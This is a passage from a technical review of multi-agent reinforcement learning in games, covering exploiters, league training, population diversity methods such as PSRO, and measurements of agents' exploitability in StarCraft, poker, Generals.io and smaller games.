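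The 20% to 50% rule keeps opponents beatable for the main agent, much as Cartlidge and Bullock's milder parasites do. In week-long comparisons, main agents from the new league had clearly higher relative population performance than those from the copied AlphaStar league, although the leagues as a whole were nearly equal. Han and colleagues also added a penalty that kept each agent close to its own copy from about 12 hours earlier, which improved results more than the new exploiters alone.

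The finished agent, TStarBot-X, won 24 out of 24 games against two players in the Master tier, and 11 out of 12 against two Grandmasters. It had a wider view of the map than AlphaStar's final version, which had to move a camera as people do. On the last of the 57 training days, it beat every past player in its league more than half the time, except for a few of the newest exploiters, so exploiters were still finding strategies it had not learned to beat when training stopped.

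### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, made their own copy of AlphaStar's league for Protoss on one map. Its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suggest that searching the whole space of strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. Their system, ROA-Star, narrows the search by giving most exploiters one human strategy to practise until the next restart:

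| Type of exploiter | Share of restarts | Starting policy | Strategy to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One with which the main agent wins most often |
| Explorative | 50% | Imitation policy | One that the main agent carries out poorly |
| Unconditioned, as in AlphaStar | 20% | Imitation policy | None |

Exploitative exploiters refine the details of a strategy that already works, such as how to control units in a fight. Explorative exploiters try strategies that the main agent has neglected. They earn a reward for each unit or building they make in the right order, up to the first mistake, so they can't collect rewards for the easy steps and skip the important ones.

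ROA-Star also trains a network to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and rewards agents for scouting that improves the prediction. After five days of training, the goal-directed exploiters produced a stronger main agent than exploiters with randomly chosen strategies. The random strategies also improved on AlphaStar's design.

After ten days, Huang and colleagues played the main agents from both systems against every model in the two leagues, with 100 games per pair:

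| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any opponent | 1% | 44% |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the worst cases by 43, so an average would have hidden most of the improvement. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, with no draws, an opponent that wins 99% of its games earns 0.98 per game and one that wins 56% earns 0.12. These are lower bounds on exploitability, and they are slightly noisy because each is the worst of many 100-game results. The copy trained for only ten days, on much less hardware than the original AlphaStar, so the 1% figure doesn't describe DeepMind's agent. The comparison also combines the effects of the new exploiters and the opponent prediction, so it doesn't isolate what the exploiters add.

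ROA-Star faced a harder test against human players than AlphaStar did. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways to find a weakness. Two chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

ROA-Star finished 12–8 against one professional and 10–10 against each of the other two. Its win rate started high and fell as the players learned more about it. It was the first to three wins against all three players, so in each drawn series it then won 7 games and lost 8 to 10. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. That is reasonable based on 60 games, but the decline suggests that the professionals were learning to exploit ROA-Star, and it might have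 lost a longer series.

### Training exploiters faster

Exploiters are expensive because each one starts far behind the main agent and often learns only from wins and losses. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the main agent's own judgment to give the exploiter feedback after every move:

exploiter's reward = reward from the game − α × γ × (main agent's estimate of its own prospects after the move)

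Here γ is the usual discount on future rewards, just below 1, and α is small. In the fighting game For Honor, a win is worth +10, a loss −10, and α is 0.01. If the main agent's value estimate after a move is +5, the exploiter loses about 0.05, and if it is −5, the exploiter gains about 0.05. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that this part of the reward is never positive, because an exploiter might otherwise prolong a good position to keep collecting it.

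A weakness of the method is that the main agent's estimates are likely to be wrong exactly where it is exploitable. If they wrongly show the main agent winning, the formula penalises an exploiter that has found the flaw. A small α limits this problem because the result of the game still counts for much more than the estimates. In Connect Four, Bairamian and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An agent that learned only from this opponent's estimates fell to a score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. With α = 0.01, the exploiter learned much faster than a standard one.

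The next experiment used a league for For Honor with one main agent and one exploiter, trained with two GPUs and one machine to run the game. An exploiter joined the league when it beat the frozen main agent 85% of the time. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 generations of exploiters in each of three runs. Two exploiters with hand-designed rewards, one for hitting the opponent and one for avoiding hits, reached 9 in their best runs, and the standard exploiter reached fewer. Later generations took far longer, as the new method reached only 16 in a 100-hour test, compared with 13 for the standard exploiter.

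The best main agents from each setup also played 1,000 duels per pair. The new method's agent won 80% against the agent trained with standard exploiters, 70% against the one trained with defensive exploiters and 66% against the one trained with aggressive exploiters. Training against more exploiters didn't always help. The agent trained with defensive exploiters won only 33% of its duels against the one trained with standard exploiters, even though it had faced more generations of exploiters. Exploiters with a narrow goal may teach a main agent to defend against only one kind of attack. These duels don't measure exploitability, because they involved only the four main agents.

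### Recent leagues and exploiters

Some recent work uses leagues without dedicated exploiters. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a rated pool of strong opponents, its own past versions and a set of deliberately weak players meant to teach it to profit from mistakes.

Other work uses exploiters to direct what an agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Nash-DQN-Exploiter, in which the main agent plays the equilibrium of its estimated payoffs while an exploiter plays a best response based on a separate estimate. The exploiter steers games into positions that the main agent plays badly, which gives the main agent practice where it most needs it.

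In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), exploiters attack a learning rule instead of a fixed policy. In each of six rounds, an exploiter trains against the frozen rule. The rule then trains against a mixture of past exploiters, copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies. The exploiter sees the rule's current policy and moves after the rule updates. This is a severe test because most real opponents wouldn't have that information.

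*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports the most direct measurement of exploitability: how much a selfish best response can take from agents that try to share a resource fairly. An unprotected group scores 6, where lower is better. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on how much agents lost in a conflict. Agents trained against one fixed adversary that always claimed the resource scored between 1.90 and 2.24. Training against the exploiters therefore worked better than training against a single unchanging opponent, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would also work better than plain self-play.

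## Does a more diverse population leave an agent less exploitable?

A more diverse population can leave an agent less exploitable if the extra policies give it practice against strategies that would otherwise beat it. The usual measures of diversity don't capture this, and controlled tests have found a benefit in some games but not in others. Exploiters in a league produce variety as a by-product of trying to win. Other methods are designed to produce it, by rewarding new policies for being different or by training one agent against many opponents.

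### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

The case for diversity depends on non-transitivity. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that the results in any symmetric zero-sum game split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the margin between two agents is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel out on average.

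Suppose agent A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If we count each agent as drawing with itself, A averages 1 point, B averages 0 and C averages −1. We use these averages as ratings, and the difference between two ratings is the predicted margin, so A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3 points.

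If a game had only the transitive part, the same agent would be best against every opponent, and self-play would be enough. In the cyclic part, an agent that improves against one opponent gets worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measure the progress of a whole population. A policy's payoff row lists its results against every opponent in the meta-game, and the gamescape is the set of all payoff rows that the population can produce by mixing its policies. The gamescape is a line in a purely transitive game and a triangle in rock-paper-scissors, where adding a second copy of Scissors leaves it unchanged.

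### Why population size might matter

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the amount of cycling in a game depends on how well the agents play. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards perfect play. A large enough population can get past the widest part.

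Suppose that average players of a game use one of three styles, which beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against the latest style can cycle through them forever. If the population contains all three, an agent that has to avoid losing to any of them can't just adopt one, because each style loses to another, so it has to find a better way to play. If the population contained only Rock and Paper, the agent could settle for Paper, which loses to Scissors.

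On this account, the population has to be big enough to cover the cycles at the agent's current level, and policies beyond that add little. But the account is about overall strength, so it leaves open whether a strong agent can still lose to an opponent that plays badly against everyone else.

### How researchers measure diversity

A large population is not necessarily diverse, since it could consist of near-copies. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures:

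| Measure | What scores highly |
|---|---|
| Effective diversity | A population whose equilibrium policies beat one another by large margins |
| Expected cardinality | A population whose policies have very different payoff rows |
| Response diversity | A new policy whose payoff row is far from every mixture of the existing rows |
| Behavioral diversity | A new policy that reaches different situations or acts differently in them |
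| Policy space diversity | A new policy that is far from every mixture of the existing policies |

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed effective diversity. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each of the nine pairings a probability of 1/9, and three of them are wins worth one point, so effective diversity is 1/3. If one policy beats all the others, effective diversity is zero. Rectified PSRO maximizes this measure by training each policy only against opponents that don't beat it. Training Rock against Paper would make it more like Scissors, so a population whose policies trained against the opponents that beat them would become less varied.

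Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified PSRO on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas, and on a related continuous game. In both, its populations outperformed those from ordinary PSRO and self-play. But they compared the populations only with one another, which can miss weaknesses against outside opponents. They also warned that rectified PSRO could fill a population with specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent. Pipeline PSRO's inventors later found a four-action game in which rectified PSRO never reaches equilibrium.

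*Diverse PSRO*, the method in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), uses expected cardinality. The measure relies on a determinantal point process, a way of drawing a random group of policies that favors groups with dissimilar payoff rows. Expected cardinality is the average size of the group:

expected cardinality = trace of [I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹]

where M is the payoff table and I is the identity matrix. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff rows are (0, −1, 1) for Rock, (1, 0, −1) for Paper and (−1, 1, 0) for Scissors. The chance of drawing a group is proportional to its weight, which is 1 for the empty group. The weight of a single policy is the squared length of its row, here 2. The weight of a pair is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows span, here 3. All three together have a weight of 0, because each row is a combination of the other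 two. The weights add up to 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 16, so the average size is (6 × 1 + 9 × 2)/16 = 1.5. For three copies of Rock facing the same opponents, every group with more than one policy has a weight of 0, and the average size is 6/7, or about 0.86.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines response and behavioral measures of diversity. Its behavioral measure compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. It compares a new policy only with the current equilibrium mixture, so a copy of an old policy that has dropped out of that mixture can count as new.

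### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Bighashdel and colleagues note in their survey that every measure in the table except policy space diversity aims to enlarge the gamescape. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability, the exploitability of the population's best mixture. The gamescape depends on which opponents are in the payoff table, whereas exploitability depends on all possible opponents.

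Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, Forfeit, which loses a point to each of the other three, illustrates both halves of the theorem. If the only opponent so far plays Rock, each policy's payoff row is a single number, and the gamescape is a range of numbers.

| Population | Gamescape against Rock | What a best response wins from the population's best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
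| Rock, Paper, Forfeit | −1 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, Paper, uniform policy | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Uniform policy only | 0 | 0 |

Adding Forfeit doubles the range without making the population any harder to exploit. Adding the uniform policy, which plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, leaves the range the same but makes the population unexploitable. The uniform policy on its own has the smallest gamescape and is unexploitable, while a population of Rock and Paper has a larger gamescape and loses 1/3 of a point per game.

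Yao and colleagues point out that a bonus for unusual payoffs can encourage a policy to lose on purpose, as the Forfeit row illustrates. They suspect this is why the method combining response and behavioral diversity turns on its gamescape bonus only later in training.

Balduzzi and colleagues had proved that if one population can play every mixture that another can, it performs at least as well against any third population. The two results are compatible, because a gamescape measured against a few opponents can grow without the population becoming able to play all of those mixtures.

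### Rewarding distance from old mixtures

Yao and colleagues proposed enlarging the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the population's policies. Their method, PSD-PSRO, chooses the new policy π that maximizes

payoff of π against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance from π to the nearest mixture of existing policies

The distance is the average KL divergence between π and the mixture at the information sets that π reaches. It compares action probabilities directly, so it can distinguish policies with identical payoff rows, such as Rock and the uniform policy in the example above. Finding the exact nearest mixture takes a lot of computation, so Yao and colleagues sample mixtures from the policy hull and use the closest one.

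The weight λ sets how much winning the method gives up for novelty. Suppose one response wins 0.30 per game and is 0.1 away from the old mixtures, while another wins 0.20 and is 0.8 away. With λ = 0.1, they score 0.31 and 0.28, so training favors the stronger response. With λ = 0.2, they score 0.32 and 0.36, so it favors the weaker one.

Yao and colleagues proved that, if training finds the exact optimum, the method enlarges the policy hull with every addition until the population contains an equilibrium. Population exploitability can't rise when the hull grows, but it may not fall either, since Forfeit also enlarges the hull. Yao and colleagues also proved that ordinary PSRO enlarges the hull with every addition until it reaches equilibrium. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the bonus to speed up training, and the case for it depends on experiments.

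### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues compared PSD-PSRO with plain PSRO and several variants, using five runs each. PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability than the others on Leduc poker and on a game in which each action is one of 888 StarCraft II policies. In a game that requires players to cover seven hills on a plane, PSD-PSRO explored all seven, while plain PSRO and rectified PSRO got stuck.

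Yao and colleagues could not calculate exact exploitability for Goofspiel with eight cards, so they played the final agents against one another. PSD-PSRO won 58% of its games against plain PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO. Rectified PSRO, which also seeks diversity, lost 61% of its games to plain PSRO. These win rates are weaker evidence than the exploitability results. The best λ was usually above zero but differed between games, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

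Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Conflux-PSRO*, object that diversity bonuses pull best responses away from winning. The population then fills up with policies that are different but weak, and exploitability hardly falls until training has explored most of the game. Their method tries to make better use of the policies it already has:

1. It picks the policies with the most weight in the meta-game's equilibrium, then keeps a varied subset of them, such as three in Leduc poker or five in Goofspiel.
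2. It trains a router that chooses which of these policies to follow at each decision.
3. It trains a single new policy to win, to imitate the router and to differ from the existing population.

In the paper's example, a person flees a faster monster across a grid. The person is caught if they follow either of two old policies to the end, but escapes if they start with one and switch to the other. A PSRO mixture can't switch policies during a game.

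In Goofspiel, where the maximum payoff is 1, Conflux-PSRO's new responses earned about 0.2 more on average against the current population than those from PSD-PSRO. Conflux-PSRO was also less exploitable at the end of training than PSD-PSRO and three other versions of PSRO in Leduc poker, Goofspiel and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, although the Liar's Dice figures are estimates from trained exploiters. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because Conflux-PSRO trains a router and its opponents as well as the new policy.

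The experiments only partly support the complaint about diversity. When the researchers removed the diversity bonus from their own method, it did considerably worse. Their results suggest giving diversity a smaller role, combined with a strong incentive to win.

A 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a direct comparison with the same amount of play for every method. Their tests of Global PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel included PSRO with and without the policy-space bonus, under four meta-solvers. The figures are estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

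| Meta-solver | Plain, 19.2 million steps | With bonus, 19.2 million | Plain, 153.6 million | With bonus, 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the meta-game | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Early in training, the bonus made the population more exploitable with every meta-solver. By the end, it had reduced exploitability with three of the four, most clearly with equal weights, though the gain with AlphaRank was smaller than the variation between runs. With the equilibrium meta-solver, which PSD-PSRO originally used, the version with the bonus was more exploitable at all eight points where Zhang and colleagues measured it. A different λ might have done better, but the pattern fits the complaint that a bonus reduces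 strength at first and helps only if training lasts long enough.

Diversity seems safer as a way to generate candidate policies than as a goal. Zhang and colleagues also added a diversity bonus of varying strength to the stage where Global PSRO generates candidates. Its selection step could then discard policies that were merely unusual. The bonus helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent.

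Zhang and colleagues also scored every method by population exploitability, which avoids a problem in some earlier comparisons. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Wang and Wellman that researchers shouldn't judge each version of PSRO by the mixture its own meta-solver recommends. The result of such a test depends on the quality of both the population and the mixture, so a method that found better policies could appear worse.

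### Training against more opponents

These experiments mostly measure how exploitable a mixture of policies is. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against many opponents makes a single agent harder to attack. Earlier research had found opponents that beat well-trained simulated robots by falling over and curling into a ball, a poor strategy against most agents. Training an agent against one such opponent protected it from that opponent but not from new ones.

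Czempin and Gleave trained each victim against n opponents at once, alternating between training the opponents against a frozen victim and training the victim against all the frozen opponents. Every policy trained for 25 million steps, so training took n + 1 times as many steps as self-play. They then froze the victim and trained new attackers for up to 50 million steps. In each setting they trained five victims from different random seeds and three attackers against each victim.

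Czempin and Gleave used two games, Simple Push and a version of Lanctot and colleagues' Laser Tag that they made zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor tries to get close to the target while keeping the defender away. Czempin and Gleave used population training for the aggressor, and the attackers played the defender.

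| | Laser Tag | Simple Push |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opponents | 20, 40, 60 or 80 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Total training compared with self-play | 21 to 81 times | 3 to 17 times |
| Attacks on self-play victims | Ahead on average in under 15 million steps | Almost twice the normal score after 25 million steps |
| Attacks on population-trained victims | Slower with more opponents, taking almost twice as many steps with 80 | No better than the training opponents after 25 million steps, whatever the population size |
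| Attacks that continued to 50 million steps | Ahead of the victims on average | Slightly ahead of the victims |

The population clearly helped in Simple Push, where two opponents worked as well as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation. This fits the spinning-top account, in which the useful population size depends on how many strategies beat one another in cycles.

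Simple Push may also have been an easy case to defend. Attackers couldn't beat self-play victims in the original game. They succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send one of 50 meaningless signals to the other. The best response is to ignore the signals, and practice against just two opponents may be enough to learn that.

The Laser Tag result is weaker. Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps in total instead of 25 million, but it increased the training needed for a successful attack by less than 15 million steps. Attackers that kept training eventually beat these victims on average. Against self-play victims, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, and the self-play victims came out as more robust over long attacks. Czempin and Gleave think the attackers' training may have been less stable against self-play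 victims. Some of those victims were also hard to attack from the start, and the averages are noisy because there were only five victims per setting.

The extra opponents in Laser Tag therefore made the agent's weaknesses slower to find, but there is no sign that they made it less exploitable in the strict sense. A delay can still be valuable because, as Czempin and Gleave note, a defender who controls access to an agent could limit how many games an attacker plays against it.

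Czempin and Gleave varied the number of opponents, not how different they were. All the opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random seeds, and the experiment did not measure how much the opponents' play varied. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would protect an agent equally well if training pushed those opponents to be as different as possible. A direct test would give each victim the same total training, vary only the diversity bonus, and then train new attackers against the frozen victims.

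## Do these methods beat plain self-play that is well tuned?

These methods did not beat well-tuned self-play in the largest comparison that measured exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five games, and standard policy-gradient methods trained by self-play ended up less exploitable than neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. The training budget was short and the set of games was narrow. The result also applies only to self-play with a strong entropy bonus, not to unregularized self-play, which cycles among strategies.

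### The policy gradient hypothesis

A policy-gradient method plays games with its current policy, estimates each action's advantage (how much better the action did than expected), and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method from 2017, also limits how much one update can change the policy. With a clipping range of 0.1, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 40%, raising it above 44% doesn't improve the training objective any further.

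Papers on games with hidden information had mostly reported PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected bad tuning, because PPO has the same three ingredients as magnetic mirror descent, which had done well in such games:

| Purpose | Magnetic mirror descent | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win more | Expected payoff | Estimated advantage |
| Stay random | Penalty for distance from a magnet policy | Entropy bonus |
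| Take small steps | Penalty for distance from the current policy | Clipping |

The second row is an exact match if the magnet is uniform, because a policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy is a constant minus its entropy. The third row is only an analogy, because clipping ignores small changes and acts only on the actions the agent sampled.

The policy gradient hypothesis is that well-tuned policy gradient methods that pull the learner towards a fixed reference match or beat deep reinforcement learning based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. This doesn't contradict the theorem on cycling, which covers learners without this pull.

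The size of the bonus probably matters for the same reason as in magnetic mirror descent, where a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. A learner that uses a small bonus without shrinking its steps may start to cycle. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent does not cover PPO, but other proofs come closer. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu et al., 2025) proves that some policy produced during self-play, though not necessarily the final one, approaches the equilibrium of the regularized game. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves convergence for regularized methods in which the players take turns updating.

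### Five games and 7,000 runs

Earlier deep-learning papers had reported exact exploitability only for small games, the largest with 24,576 information sets. An agent in a small game visits the same few situations over and over and has to get their probabilities almost exactly right. In a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote their fast exploitability code for five bigger games:

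| Game | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

If a player in one of the four board games tries to use a cell that holds a hidden piece, they choose again under the ordinary rules and lose the turn under the abrupt rules. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The first player in Dark Hex can always win.

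The seven algorithms were PPO, a variant of it called phasic policy gradient (PPG), magnetic mirror descent, R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and ESCHER. All used the same size of network and the same optimizer. The experiment had two stages:

1. **Tuning.** For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings. They mostly multiplied each default value by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. Each combination ran for 10 million steps with three random seeds, which made 5,250 runs.
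2. **Evaluation.** They took the five best combinations for each algorithm in each game and ran them again with ten new seeds, which made another 1,750 runs.

The best of 50 combinations usually scores well partly by luck, especially with only three seeds each. Reporting its tuning score would favor whichever algorithm had the noisiest results, and evaluating it on new seeds removes that advantage.

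### What they found

PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent were the least exploitable, with about equal results. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did badly except in Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. Dark Hex probably suits PSRO because the first player needs only a single deterministic policy, and PSRO can stop once it finds one.

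The appendix shows how badly PSRO did across the 50 combinations. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game. Rudolph and colleagues also tried training each new policy for longer, in case the responses had been too weak:

| Game | Best tenth of settings, up to 8,000 games per response | Median setting, up to 8,000 games | Best tenth, up to 160,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
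| Dark Hex | 0.72 or lower | 1.00 | 0.97 or lower |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 or lower | 1.00 | 0.93 or lower |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 or lower | 0.99 | 0.88 or lower |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 or lower | 0.99 | 0.93 or lower |

Training each response for longer made the results worse, probably because it left time for fewer policies. At about ten moves a game, a response trained for 160,000 games uses 1.6 million of the 10 million steps.

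The winners were not close to equilibrium either. In a check against earlier published results, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. At 0.20, a best response wins 60% of its games. Methods that store the whole policy in a table did far better. Discounted CFR reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in three of the board games after 512 rounds. In the same three games, exact fictitious play was 60 to 580 times as exploitable as CFR+. The weakness of its neural version may therefore come partly from fictitious play itself, and not only from the approximations.

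Direct matches gave a similar ranking. PPO won 0.09 to 0.28 per match against neural fictitious self-play and 0.28 to 0.49 against PSRO, depending on the game. The three policy-gradient methods were within 0.03 of one another. An early version of the paper also reports that the policy-gradient methods generally won more from PSRO than a near-equilibrium policy did, even though they were more exploitable.

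The entropy bonus had a large effect. Averaged over the games, the best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01, so a researcher who ran PPO with default settings would have had a weak baseline.

### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established the hypothesis. Four of their five games are played on a 3×3 board with hidden moves, and they doubt the ranking would be the same in all games. They tested only the original PSRO and the original neural fictitious self-play, although each has many successors. Every algorithm also seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run could change the ranking.

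The tuning may also have favored policy gradients. Their starting entropy coefficient came from the work on magnetic mirror descent, which had already used two of the five games. The starting settings for neural fictitious self-play came mostly from an example script for Leduc poker, with a learning rate of 0.01, 40 times PPO's default. The search changed a setting by at most a factor of eight, so the lowest learning rate it tried for neural fictitious self-play was still five times PPO's default. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that good settings may lie outside their search range.

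Later papers have built on the comparison more than they have repeated it. *NashPG* (2025) uses the released code to score a new policy-gradient method on the two abrupt games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces another policy-gradient method, which was over 15% less exploitable than PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent on three of the five games and used about 5% more computation. Its baselines were also policy-gradient methods, so it adds no evidence about population methods. Zhang and colleagues tested a population method, Global PSRO, on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and a Liar's Dice game with one three-sided die per player, none of which is among the five. It remains unclear whether the best recent version of PSRO would beat a tuned PPO.

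### The Generals.io agent

All five games are much smaller than StarCraft, where DeepMind used a league, and Generals.io is somewhere in between. Two players spread armies over a grid of up to 23×23 cells, see only their own cells and the ones next to them, and win by capturing the opponent's general. They move simultaneously, twice a second.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a network of 15 million parameters with PPO. The network played only against its current self, its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it learned nothing from human games. Random players almost never capture a general that is far away, so training started with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The entropy coefficient fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 during training, which took seven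 days on four H200 GPUs and about 40 billion turns of play.

The same frozen network then played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Its records include the following, with the games against the two strongest people counted up to 20 September:

| Opponent | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People rated below 80 | 346 | 88% |
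| People rated 100 or above | 158 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa, one of the two strongest players | 256 | 74% |
| shimatetsu, the other | 50 | 64% |
| Human.exe, the best rule-based bot | 13 | 100% |
| zero v3, an earlier learned agent | 23 | 96% |

Straka's account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, adds that the two top players knew they were facing a bot. Mithraaaa could therefore look for a weakness over 256 games, compared with 20 in Niemeijer's main series against Ataraxos. But Mithraaaa's were ordinary ladder games, with no prize for finding a weakness.

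Straka and colleagues do not report training an exploiter against the agent. The game is symmetric, so any opponent that won more than half its games in the long run would prove that the agent is exploitable. Neither of the top players came close to that rate. Straka has published the agent and a fast simulator, so other researchers could train an exploiter. Some have built on them, and when Straka wrote the account the agent had fallen to second on the ladder.

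#### What the ablations tested

Straka and colleagues tested four of their design choices:

- **Averaging the weights.** The deployed network was a running average over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. It beat the latest network at every checkpoint after the first few thousand iterations, by 65 Elo points on average and by 32 at the end, which is a win rate of about 55%. They suggest that the average remembers how to handle opponents that the latest network no longer meets. If so, it does part of the job of a population at almost no cost.
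- **Skipping uninformative moves.** Training only on the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, made each iteration cheaper. After 24 hours, runs that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that kept them all.
- **Rewarding progress.** A bonus for gaining land and army put agents 150 points ahead after 24 hours, but only 90 ahead after 48. The final agent did without it.
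- **Schedules.** Three ways of lowering the learning rate and entropy coefficient gave similar strength, with one run each. In the fighting game of *FootsiesGym* (2026), PPO also did about equally well with and without a schedule.

None of these ablations added past opponents, so the experiment shows that a strong agent doesn't need a league in this game, but not whether a league would have helped. The earlier agent, zero v3, trained against a pool of three past versions. It lost 22 of 23 games to the new agent, but this is weak evidence about the pool because the new agent had a few hundred times as much practice. On the smaller budget, plain self-play had settled on all-out attack, which people who defended well could beat. Straka fixed this with progress rewards and the pool, and thinks most of the improvement came from the rewards. Plain self-play may therefore need a lot of experience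 before it works well without such help.

### Winning more games and leaving less to exploit

The claim that population methods produce agents that win more games is easy to confuse with the claim that they produce less exploitable agents for the same amount of computation.

AlphaStar provides the best evidence that exploiters help, since adding them to its league raised the main agent's rating by almost 300 points. In the same ablations, keeping past opponents added only 21 points to plain self-play. Large games don't always require a league, as agents for Generals.io and Stratego (Ataraxos) trained without one. In Rudolph and colleagues' matches, the population methods lost to plain self-play.

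The second claim, that these methods beat well-tuned self-play, has had fewer tests, and the results so far are mostly unfavorable. Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of steps and found PSRO far more exploitable than PPO. Czempin and Gleave made agents harder to attack by training them against populations, but this took up to 81 times as much training as self-play.

*Reinforcement Learning* trained PPO exploiters to convergence against frozen agents on each side of a two-player game. The exploiters succeeded 96% and 91% of the time against agents from independent PPO, in which two learners train against each other, and 97% and 88% of the time against agents from PSRO. The differences between the two methods are within the reported margins of error. Exploiters beat an agent trained in the single-player version 99% of the time on both sides, and the paper concludes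 that PSRO and leagues can improve robustness. But independent PPO improved on the single-player agent by about as much as PSRO did, and exploiters still beat both at least 88% of the time.

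## How exploitable are the resulting agents in large games?

Researchers have found ways to win heavily against agents in most large games where they have tested exploitability. The main exception is Cepheus, which can lose no more than about 1 mbb/g in limit hold'em, a maximum that researchers computed exactly. In larger games, they can only build an opponent and report what it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability, or watch how the agent does against people.

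### Exact results in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions. An ordinary best-response calculation visits every one, which would take ten years at three billion positions a second. Before 2011, nobody knew how exploitable the leading programs were. Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation to about a day with four changes:

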